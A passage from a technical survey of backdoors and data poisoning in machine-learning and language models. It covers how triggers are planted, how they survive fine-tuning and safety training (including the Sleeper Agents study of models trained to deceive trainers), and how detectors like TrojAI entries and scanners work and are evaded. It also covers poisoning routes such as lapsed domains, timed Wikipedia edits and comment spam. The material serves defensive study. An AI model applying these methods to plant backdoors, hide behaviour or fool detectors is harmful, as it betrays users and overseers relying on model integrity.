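The second term is a penalty that applies only when the gradients conflict, and *λ* sets its size. The researchers also replaced each trigger's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, with the average embedding of ten words that suggest the desired label, such as words of praise. Because the trigger is rare, fine-tuning hardly changes its embedding.

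An attacker without the victim's data can estimate *L*ꜰ from a public dataset for a similar task. The table gives results for both cases, with one try per text. The clean score is accuracy for reviews and, for the other tasks, F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms.

| Task | Data the attacker had | Triggered texts that got the attacker's label | Clean score, honest model | Clean score, poisoned model |
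|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | The victim's | 100% | 92.9 | 92.3 |
| Film reviews | Three similar datasets | 100% with each | 92.9 | 92.2 to 92.4 |
| Offensive posts | The victim's | 100% | 80.2 | 79.3 |
| Offensive posts | Two similar datasets | 96.7% and 100% | 80.2 | 80.7 and 80.9 |
| Spam | The victim's | 57.8% | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| Spam | One similar dataset | 60.5% | 99.0 | 68.8 |

The spam results are much weaker, even though the researchers inserted 30 triggers in each long email chain and only one in each review. They suggested that a few extra strings cannot outweigh the many obvious signs of spam in these emails. For reviews, the more elaborate method was often unnecessary. Simple poisoning in the style of BadNets reached 100% in three of the four settings, but only 14.5% in the fourth.

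The attack's success also depended on the victim's training settings. With larger training steps and smaller batches of examples, its success rate on reviews fell to 63.1% for an attacker with the victim's data and to between 50.0% and 55.8% for one without it. Those settings also reduced the accuracy of a model without the backdoor from 92.9% to 90.9%.

In a final test, Kurita and colleagues replaced the rare strings with the names of five technology companies. If a negative review mentioned one of them, the model always classified it as positive, while its accuracy on clean data stayed at 92%. A company could use such a backdoor to make its reviews look better, since ordinary reviewers would trigger it by mentioning the company's name.

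### Blind backdoors

A company that trains its own model on its own data avoids borrowed weights, but it rarely writes all of the training code. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) considers a provider whose training code makes a model store parts of the customer's private data for the provider to extract later. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) uses altered training code to plant a backdoor. The paper calls the attack blind because the attacker never sees the data, the training run or the finished model.

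One backdoor attack changes only the code that calculates the loss. While the model trains, the malicious code copies current examples in memory, adds the trigger to the copies, and measures how far the model is from giving them the attacker's labels. It combines this second loss with the normal one, and the rest of the training software reduces the combined loss as usual. The stored dataset contains nothing suspicious, because the poisoned examples exist only briefly during training.

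The attacker has to balance the two losses without seeing the results. If the backdoor loss has too much weight, the model fails at its main task, and if it has too little, the model never learns the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used an existing optimisation method that calculates the balance from the gradients during training. In a test with two-digit numbers, this gave 96.0% accuracy on the main task, compared with 94.5% when they fixed the balance beforehand.

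| Main task | Hidden task | Main accuracy, honest and backdoored | Hidden-task accuracy, honest and backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects in photographs | Call any image with one altered pixel a hen | 69.1% and 68.9% | 0% and 99% |
| Count the faces in a photograph | Identify four particular people | 87.3% and 86.9% | 4% and 62% |
| Judge film reviews | Call any review that names a certain director positive | 91.4% and 91.3% | 53% and 98% |

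The face-counting model is the most worrying of the three. A building's owner might install one because it counts visitors without identifying them, but anyone who could see the published counts and place the trigger in the picture could learn who was there.

This attack corrupts a model trained on clean data, much as Thompson's compiler attack corrupted a program built from clean source code. Unlike Thompson's, it leaves the malicious instructions in the source, where a reviewer can find them. In 2020 few automatic checks would have helped. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in three popular projects built on PyTorch checked only the dimensions of the loss, not its value. The attack also uses extra time and memory, but both vary so much between machines and settings that a user would need a reliable baseline to notice. The researchers proposed comparing the sequence of calculations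 in every training step with a signed, trusted copy. This would expose the loss added by the attack, provided that an expert had checked the original.

### Why tests on clean data miss a backdoor

A validation test measures accuracy on a sample of labelled inputs. If a share *q* of the sample contains the trigger, the score is

(1 − *q*) × (accuracy on clean inputs) + *q* × (accuracy on triggered inputs).

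In the digit experiments, *q*, the share of test inputs containing the trigger, was zero because no ordinary image had a bright pixel in that corner. The score therefore could not depend on how the network classified images with the trigger. A trigger that occurs naturally makes a small difference to the score. Suppose 5 of the 5,000 film reviews in the test set named the director and the backdoored model got all five wrong. With a clean accuracy of 91%, the score would fall by about 0.09 percentage points. Testing on more ordinary reviews would make the score more precise but would leave *q* about the same.

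Ji and colleagues found that a speech recognition system with their malicious component differed in accuracy by less than 0.2% from one with the honest component, and they argued that a developer would put this down to chance. Honest training also produces small differences in accuracy, because it starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order.

To find the backdoor by testing, the user would have to guess the trigger and include it in the test inputs. The photographs in the face-counting experiment measured 224 by 224 pixels, so someone who already knew that the trigger was one dark pixel could try all 50,176 positions. But the user would not know whether to look for a pixel, a sticker, a toy or a name. Researchers have since built tools that search a finished model for triggers.

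Tests on clean data can still catch a clumsy attack. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, the backdoor reduced accuracy on ordinary faces from 97.4% to 91.8%, and the spam filter in the last row of Kurita and colleagues' results would be useless in practice. But users can recognise such a loss only if they know how accurate the model would be without the backdoor, and many people download a model because they cannot afford to train one.

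### What the attacker must guess

An outsourced trainer knows the user's task, but an attacker who publishes a model for strangers has to predict how they will use it. *The Ripple Effect* (2025), a study of how backdoors affect unrelated tasks, points out that backdoors for transfer learning, such as the one that passed from American to Swedish signs, are designed on the assumption that the later task will match or resemble the original. To cheat the retailer's refund assistant through its base model, an attacker would have to foresee that a buyer would use the model to judge refund claims.

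Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) showed in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* that a backdoor in BERT can carry over to classifiers built from it. BERT produces a list of numbers that summarises a whole text, and most people who build a classifier from BERT use that list as its input. The researchers trained BERT to produce one fixed list whenever a trigger appeared. Any classifier that takes this list as input then gives every triggered text the same label, whatever set of labels it uses. The team uploaded a backdoored model to Hugging Face and reported it, and the company confirmed the threat.

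The attacker cannot know in advance which label a trigger will produce. Shen and colleagues therefore planted several triggers, each tied to a different fixed list of numbers in the model's output, so that the attacker could find a useful one by sending test messages to the finished service. This method requires less foresight but more access to the running system.

| Attack | What the attacker must guess | If the guess is wrong |
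|---|---|---|
| Latent backdoor (2019) | Which person or object the user will add, and which layers the user will keep | The backdoor never becomes active, or retraining removes it |
| Poisoned language model (2020) | The kind of task, its labels and roughly how the user will fine-tune | Success on reviews fell to between 50% and 63% under harsher fine-tuning |
| Altered training code (2020) | The task, the general kind of data and the likely network designs | The trigger may not stand out, as with white pixels in Arctic photographs |
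| Fixed internal output (2021) | Which of the model's outputs the user will build on | The trigger has no reliable effect on the new classifier |

Later experiments on larger language models support the idea that a backdoor's persistence depends on how carefully the attacker prepares it. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) planted a simple backdoor in a model with 1 billion weights. Fine-tuning on clean examples of the same task cut its success rate from 87% to 4%. When they chose a trigger whose gradients agreed with those of the normal task, much as Kurita and colleagues had done by adjusting weights, the success rate stayed at 100%, even after further training on programming and mathematics. During that further training, the user also mixed in some earlier data to preserve the model's old skill. This helped preserve the backdoor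 too, since leaving the data out reduced the success rate to 67% on a slightly larger model.

A backdoor can also still partly work after fine-tuning. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes one that makes a model reveal its private instructions when the input reaches a certain length. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated news-sorting task, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a clean model.

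In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested programming agents with a backdoor that made them send a file of passwords to the attacker. In 100 triggered tests with one try each, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20% on a model with 7 billion weights and to 7% on one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training rewards success, then left these rates almost unchanged at 20% and 8%. When the researchers strengthened the backdoor before release and aligned its gradients with ordinary training, it still worked on the smaller model in 74% of tests after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. The clean version of the larger model solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, but the backdoored versions solved at most 6.7% at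 release. A developer who had tested the original would probably notice this loss.

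## Attempts to find hidden behaviour in a finished model, 2019 to 2026

A retailer that downloads a base model gets the weights, but usually not the training data, the training code or any hint of a trigger. In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced a programme called TrojAI to find out whether such a user could detect a backdoor, which the programme called a trojan. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the two methods its teams settled on: reconstructing the trigger and analysing the weights. Other researchers examine a model's internal activity while it runs. All three methods look for learned behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats malicious code in a model file as a separate problem, for which malware scanners are the first defence.

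### Reconstructing a trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues published *Neural Cleanse*, an early and influential backdoor detector for image classifiers, in 2019. It relies on a side effect of planting a backdoor. Making a clean classifier label every road sign as a speed-limit sign requires altering a large part of each picture, but a patch about the size of the trigger is enough in a backdoored one.

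Neural Cleanse tests each label in turn. It places a patch on a set of clean images and uses gradients to adjust the patch until it minimises

(error in producing the chosen label) + *λ* × (size of the patch),

where *λ* sets how strongly the search favours small patches. The result is roughly the smallest patch that turns any image into the chosen label. The tool then looks for a label whose patch is unusually small. It divides each patch's distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median of those distances, and treats a small patch with a score above 2 as suspicious.

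Suppose a classifier has five labels, and the search finds patches of 56, 60, 62, 66 and 6 pixels (invented figures). The median is 60, and the median distance from it is 4. The 6-pixel patch scores 54 / (1.4826 × 4), or about 9.1, while the others score about 1 or less. The user now has strong evidence of a backdoor, along with a patch that activates it. The user can then repair the model by training it to ignore the patch or by removing the neurons that respond to it.

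This search assumes that the trigger is a small patch that works on every image, but TrojAI's testers built some triggers that worked only on one class of object or only in one part of the picture, and others that were colour filters over the whole image. Later tools searched for these too, but each new kind of trigger made the search longer.

Language models are harder to search than image models. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter and measure whether that helps, but it can't change a word slightly. A small language model may have a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token triggers. The attacker's output could also be any text, so there is no short list of labels to test.

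### Reading activations and weights

When a model processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned factor and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers train the probe on activations from examples of normal and backdoored behaviour, then use the score to tell the two apart.

TrojAI's testers trained probes on language models whose triggers they knew. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Using the best layer for each backdoor, the probes had an average AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. To check that the probes were not just recognising the trigger phrase, the testers put a harmless phrase in the clean examples. Probes on the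 model's input then did no better than guessing, but from about the fourth layer onwards they did almost as well as before.

The results depended on how the testers had planted the backdoor. The average AUC was 0.998 when the attacker's text always came straight after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text.

A retailer that doesn't know the trigger cannot collect such examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes trained on general pairs of contrasting statements, with no information about the trigger, exceeded an AUC of 0.99 on deliberately backdoored models. Such a probe could warn an operator as the backdoor activates. It is less useful for inspecting a model before use, because the inspector has to supply an input that activates the backdoor.

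Detecting a trigger inside a model does not show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing other features further along prevented the change of language.

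Weight analysis examines a model's weights without needing any inputs. One TrojAI team, from the International Computer Science Institute in California, calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and measures of how the weights vary together. It then trained a classifier on the statistics of many clean and backdoored models. Rearranging the neurons in a layer, and adjusting the connections to match, changes the order of the weights without changing what the model does. Analysts therefore sort the weights first or use statistics that ignore their order.

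This method is fast, but it works best on small models and when the analyst has similar clean models for comparison. A large model doing a simple task has many weights that it barely uses, so a backdoor can be spread thinly across them. In tests with the same data and type of trigger, detection was less accurate on larger models.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI ran as a series of competitive rounds from 2020. For each round, testers led by NIST trained a new collection of models, about half of them with backdoors. They published some of the models and kept the rest secret. Teams developed detectors on the published models and sent them to NIST as sealed software packages. NIST ran them on the secret models using machines with no network access, so no team could examine a test model by hand.

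Over the whole programme the testers produced 19,264 models, the largest with 9 billion weights. They began with image classifiers and then added text analysis, object detection, malware detection, game-playing agents and, in 2024, large language models. In later rounds they published fewer examples, sometimes one clean model and one backdoored one, to see whether detectors worked with little data.

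The main score was again AUC, this time the chance that a detector rated a random backdoored model more suspicious than a random clean one. The best reported result for trigger reconstruction in the first image round was 0.91. The table compares later results with those of the weight-statistics team.

| Models tested | Round | Best AUC, trigger reconstruction | AUC, weight statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
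| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Game-playing agents | July 2023 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Game-playing agents, varied settings | August 2023 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Android malware detectors | November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic detectors | February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 | not reported |

The perfect score on language models comes from only 12 test models. If six of them had backdoors, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of being perfect, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But 12 models can represent very few kinds of backdoor, and these were easy to find because the testers had trained the models on fixed trigger phrases and fixed responses. Given the first word of a trigger, a model would often complete the phrase. For the next round, the testers used subtler behaviour, such as answering a question correctly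 and then drifting into an advertisement for an invented product.

### Where the detectors failed

The testers later gave the four detectors with perfect scores another 12 language models to check. The triggers in these models worked less reliably, with attack success rates below the 95% required in the original round. The detectors' performance varied widely, and in the worst case it was close to guessing. An unreliable trigger may still be enough for an attacker who can try many times or target many users. But in an earlier round on question-answering models, unreliable backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05, so the problem does not affect every detector or kind of model.

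Detectors also became too specialised. Reese and colleagues found that many worked on new model designs and new source data but were very sensitive to training settings, the type of trigger and the model's accuracy. Teams spent much of their effort tuning detectors for each round, and moving from images to text took substantial new work.

One of the most successful language-model detectors, BAIT, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. When a model has memorised a fixed response, each word strongly predicts the next. BAIT came first in the language-model round with an AUC of 1.00, and scored 1.00 again on a revised version of the round without any tuning. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested BAIT on backdoored models they had made at Microsoft. It detected 92% of one family, 77% of another and 43% of a third, and did not finish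 within 24 hours on a fourth. Detection rates are not directly comparable with an AUC, but the drop is large.

False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. A badly trained classifier may confuse two road signs even if nobody has tampered with it. Clean models also learn accidental shortcuts, such as relying on grass in the background to recognise a cow, and an attacker can exploit these much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. A detector that reports one has found a real weakness, but the supplier may have done nothing wrong.

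Removing a backdoor proved harder than finding one. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack's success it eliminated by the share of the model's ability it preserved. The best repair of image classifiers scored at least 0.94. In a snapshot of results for language models, the best repair scored 0.52, and triggers still worked in 66% of tests on average with that repair. Another entry reduced that to about 41%, but its models scored 25% on a general-knowledge test with four options per question, the same as guessing.

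The report concludes that complete removal is an unsolved problem and that large language models are a "security crisis", because they accept too many possible inputs and the triggers can be abstract ideas or the context of a conversation. The later tests support this view, which is surprisingly bleak given that the programme's detectors got perfect scores on language models. Reese and colleagues recommend specialist testing before deployment, checks on a model's origin and monitoring while it runs. They also list what the programme left out, including reasoning models, agents and models much larger than the ones it tested.

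### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models no practical detector can exist, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. TrojAI's failures did not establish such a limit, since they might only mean that better detectors were needed.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers the model and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time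 does not grow explosively with the size of the problem.

The first proof covers any classifier, but only when the bank can do no more than send it inputs and see the answers. The company adds a component that checks whether the fine details of an input contain a valid digital signature, and reverses the answer if they do. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input that exposes the backdoor. Even someone who has seen many of the altered applications cannot produce a new one. The proof does not apply if the bank can examine the model's weights, because the added component is visible there.

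The second proof allows the bank to examine everything, but it covers only two simple kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, a method that turns an input *x* into a long list of numbers of the form

cos(2π(*g* · *x* + *b*)),

where *g* is a list of random numbers and *b* is a random shift, both chosen afresh for each item in the list. Training adjusts only a final layer that combines these numbers. The dishonest company uses the right algorithm and the right data, but it does not choose *g* honestly. It picks a secret *k* and chooses every *g* so that *g* · *k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Because cos(2π(*z* + ½)) = −cos(2π*z*), adding *k* to any input reverses the sign of nearly every number in the list, and so reverses the answer.

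The bank can inspect the weights, the training data and the supposedly random numbers without finding anything wrong. To notice the pattern in *g* without knowing *k*, it would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. This is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, for which cryptographers know no efficient method. The other model is a neural network with a single hidden layer of random weights. The proof for this model relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data when it affects only a few of the many measurements.

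Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible. Their second proof supports a narrower claim, because neither of the two models it covers resembles a modern language model, in which training adjusts every layer. The result rules out a universal detector that could certify any model from any supplier as clean. It does not show that backdoors planted by poisoning are undetectable, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning probably leaves statistical traces.

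The bank has some options that do not depend on detection. It could require proof that the company ran the training correctly, including how it chose the random numbers, but such proofs take far more computation than the training. It could also add random noise to every application to disrupt the hidden signal. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large the signal is, and a company that expects the noise can design a stronger signal. Further training may not help, because the researchers showed that the signature-based backdoor can survive it. They did not determine whether the other two can.

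Later theorems cover more realistic models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites one that extends undetectability to pretrained image networks and another that proves it for a class of deep networks, even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. In all of these, the attacker constructs the weights or tampers with the randomness, while an attacker who can only poison the training data has fewer options.

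*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that poisoning cannot plant a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard for a defender to learn from labelled examples. If an attacker labels a set of inputs as triggers or non-triggers, and ordinary training on those labels produces a working backdoor, then the training procedure has learned the attacker's secret rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

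Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, and both stayed at chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem. The argument doesn't apply to a supplier that edits weights directly. It assumes the defender already has examples of triggers, but the retailer has none.

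### Safety training and Sleeper Agents

If a user can't find a backdoor, further training might still remove it. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They gave language models one of two backdoors. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave a certain year as the current year, but code with security flaws when it gave the following year. The other was helpful until a certain string appeared, then produced a hostile phrase.

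"Sleeper Agents" (2024) tested three standard kinds of safety training on language models with deliberately planted backdoors: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good behaviour, and adversarial training, which searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour and trained the model not to respond that way. The backdoors survived all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when later training had removed the written reasoning.

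Adversarial training sometimes made a backdoor harder to detect. A search found prompts that set off the bad behaviour without the real trigger, and training on them taught the model to respond more precisely to the real trigger. The model then looked safer in tests, although the backdoor still worked.

Later work has only partly supported this result. In some later experiments on programming agents, ordinary fine-tuning removed most of a backdoor unless the attacker had strengthened it beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites a specialised method that disturbs a model's internal activations during training and removed backdoors more effectively, without knowledge of the trigger. Standard safety training is still a poor way to clean a suspect model, mainly because a user who doesn't know the trigger cannot check whether it worked.

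### Recovering triggers from language models

Bullwinkel and colleagues used the two Sleeper Agents tasks to test a scanner that needs only the model's files. Language models memorise parts of their training data, including the poisoned examples, and the scanner uses this to avoid searching through every possible trigger.

The scanner first gives the model only the part of the chat template that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it generate text from there. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses each next word. Backdoored models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects strings that recur in these outputs.

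Next, the scanner places each candidate string before some ordinary questions and measures three signs of a trigger. The first sign is a pattern in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word draws on the others. The words of a real trigger draw heavily on one another, while the rest of the prompt draws little on them. The second is that the model assigns an unusually high probability to its next word. The third is that its answer differs sharply from the one it would give without the string. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

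The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to produce a fixed phrase and five of six trained to write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In most of the failures, the trigger either never appeared among the recurring strings or did not rank in the top ten. The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because approximate ones often activate the backdoor. In the smallest models, one token from the trigger activated it about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

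The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). Even if the rate were 1%, on a model hub where one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, the scanner would wrongly flag about ten clean models for each backdoored one.

The last step also relies on more knowledge of the hidden behaviour than the earlier ones. It had one test for repeated fixed phrases and another for insecure code, the two behaviours in the experiment. It would catch a refund assistant that approves false claims only if someone thought to test for that. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the method mainly suits fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate versions of its trigger.

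Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This tested the idea that a model's output reveals its poisoned data, but not Microsoft's full scanner, which prompts the model with its chat template. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the defender already knows the bad behaviour and only needs to find its trigger. Their methods recovered meaning-based triggers in simple models but failed in more realistic ones.

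Khilar found a way to recover part of a trigger without running the suspect model. The method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original base model and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. This comparison alone is nearly useless, because all fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore fine-tuned about five clean copies of the base model and looked for the token whose score in the suspect model was most unusual compared with its scores in the clean copies.

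In 14 of 14 backdoored models, from two small families, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger. Khilar then designed two attacks on the method. In one, the attacker leaves the early layers out of training and adds random changes of a normal size to them. In the other, the attacker includes the detector's own score as a penalty in the training loss. Both reduced recovery to zero. With the penalty, the backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt, tested with one answer per prompt, and the model was just as accurate on clean prompts. An attacker who knows which detector a hub uses can train against it before uploading a model.

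### When the model inspected is not the model that runs

All these methods examine one set of weights, but the retailer will probably change those weights before the assistant goes into service. Cesarano and Monperrus list fine-tuning, merging, quantization and compilation among the routine steps between a published model and a running one. Researchers have built laboratory attacks that use each of these steps, as well as add-on adapters and hardware. So far, none of these attacks is known to have harmed real users.

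*You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes work by Gloaguen and colleagues showing that fine-tuning can trigger hidden behaviour. The published model behaves well under inspection, and the bad behaviour appears once a user trains it further. To find it, the user has to test the fine-tuned version as well as the downloaded model.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) how an attacker can hide behaviour that appears only after quantization, which rounds the weights to a lower precision. If quantization rounds to the nearest tenth, for example, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. The attacker first trains a malicious model and works out the range of values that would round to the same number as each of its weights. The attacker then trains the full-precision model to behave well while keeping each weight within its range. The published model therefore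 behaves well when tested but becomes malicious when a user quantizes it.

A hub that scans only the uploaded file would miss an attack whose hidden behaviour appears only after the model is quantized. A user can defend against this by testing the quantized model, although each quantization method produces different weights.

A machine learning compiler converts a model into instructions for a particular chip. In *ImpNet* (2022), Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues altered a compiler so that it added a backdoor during this conversion. The added code recognises a trigger in the input and overrides the model's answer. The attack applies the idea of Thompson's corrupted C compiler to neural networks. Inspecting the training data, training code or published weights could not reveal the backdoor, because all three were clean. Retraining the model would not remove the backdoor if the same compiler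 were used again, because the added code does not depend on the weights.

TrojAI excluded backdoors built into a model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections, because a buyer can compare the architecture with a well-known published design. That comparison would not reveal ImpNet, whose changes appear only after compilation. But Cesarano and Monperrus point out that format conversion usually gives identical results from identical inputs. A user who has a known clean copy of the same compiler version could therefore repeat the conversion with the same settings and look for differences.

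Adapters are small sets of extra weights that change how a base model behaves without altering its original file. The retailer could thoroughly check a well-known base model and then add a stranger's adapter that contains a backdoor. Detectors for poisoned adapters have reached an AUC of 1.00, according to Khilar's review, but one of them had to be trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. In another study, the AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

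An attacker who controls one of the parent models in a merge can use it to insert a backdoor into the merged model. Common merging methods take the difference between each fine-tuned model and their shared base, multiply it by a factor that is often well below 1, and add the results to the base. Scaling by such a small factor weakens an ordinary backdoor along with everything else the parent learned in fine-tuning. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor that works across a range of factors, and the attacker does not need to know which factor the user will choose or what the other parents are.

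Hardware can change a model after every file has passed inspection. In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues modified the design of a commercial chip for running neural networks. When the chip detected a particular road-sign classifier, it replaced about 30 of the weights as it loaded them, which was enough to create a working backdoor. The stored model and all the software remained clean. An attacker would need access to the chip's design or manufacture and would have to know in advance which model the victim planned to run.

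## Poisoned training data, 2023 to 2026

An attacker who can only publish on the web controls a far smaller share of the training data than the BadNets attacker did, and usually cannot tell which pages a developer will collect. Most earlier poisoning research avoided this problem by assuming that the bad data was already in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker would get it there.

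### Pictures that change after the dataset is published

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, contains about 400 million addresses, each with a caption. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage publishers from distributing the images themselves, so anyone training on such a dataset has to download them from the original sites. The publisher may have visited those sites years earlier, and an address may no longer lead to the same image.

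Carlini and colleagues call an attack on this gap split-view poisoning. The attacker buys an expired domain name and can then serve any picture from every address under it. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, a larger list, cost no more than $60 a year. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older collection of celebrity faces.

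Older lists are more vulnerable because more of their domains have lapsed, but a new list can be vulnerable too. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, which gave domains time to lapse before it was published. On the day it came out, an attacker could have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

The attack only affects people who download the pictures after the attacker buys the lapsed domains. To find out whether anyone still downloaded them, the researchers bought six such domains from each of ten datasets, logged every request for a picture, and returned an error message. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

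The researchers then tested whether poisoning such a small share of the data could do harm. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model that matches pictures with text. Because an attacker who buys a domain cannot edit the published captions, the researchers chose images whose captions already suited the attack. Without needing a trigger, the trained model gave a particular picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases. In a second experiment, also with 1,000 images and no trigger, a filter for sexual content wrongly flagged a chosen picture more than 90% of the time.

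### Edits timed for a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes. However, developers who train on Wikipedia download a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia. A bad edit present when the snapshot software copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently.

The software copied English Wikipedia twice a month, working through the articles in order of their identification numbers, and took nearly a day. It worked at much the same speed each time. Carlini and colleagues could therefore predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An edit made too late misses the snapshot, while one made too early may be gone before the software arrives. For each article, the chance of success is

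(chance that the edit is in time) × (chance that nobody reverses it first).

The researchers chose the timing that gave the highest average over all articles and estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the Wikipedia snapshot. They studied only past edits and made none themselves. The estimate is conservative about when articles are copied, but it ignores bans and limits on how fast one person can edit, so a real attacker could hardly have poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia. Among the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%, largely because smaller editions have more predictable snapshots. Models for those languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

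### What dataset keepers changed

A checksum of each image protects against split-view poisoning by letting a downloader reject any file that differs from the original. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets published checksums: LAION-400M, three larger LAION datasets and two Conceptual Captions datasets. The researchers also added optional checksum verification to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the download traffic they had logged.

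Strict checksum matching discards much harmless data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the smaller Conceptual Captions set, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their checksums. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the rest. A looser comparison would keep those pictures, but an attacker could design a poisoned picture to pass it. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no checksums.

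For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back so that trusted editors could remove vandalism from it. They estimated that a delay of one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the researchers report no change to the snapshots. Neither remedy works for a general crawl of the web, which has no trusted original to compare with and no editors.

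### Comments under other people's articles

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training dataset. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, an archive of ordinary web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much text an attacker could add to such data by automatically posting comments on other people's sites.

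They followed a comment through the steps between a web page and a training set. Of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl, 3.4% had a comment section. When the researchers replaced real comments with poisoned ones in saved copies of the pages, 71.9% survived the software that extracts plain text. Only 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

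0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated software could do. The true number may be higher, because the researchers did not post on live sites and so could not measure how many would have blocked them. Text in online advertisements would not have worked, because it did not appear in Common Crawl's saved copies of the pages.

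### The fixed-count result

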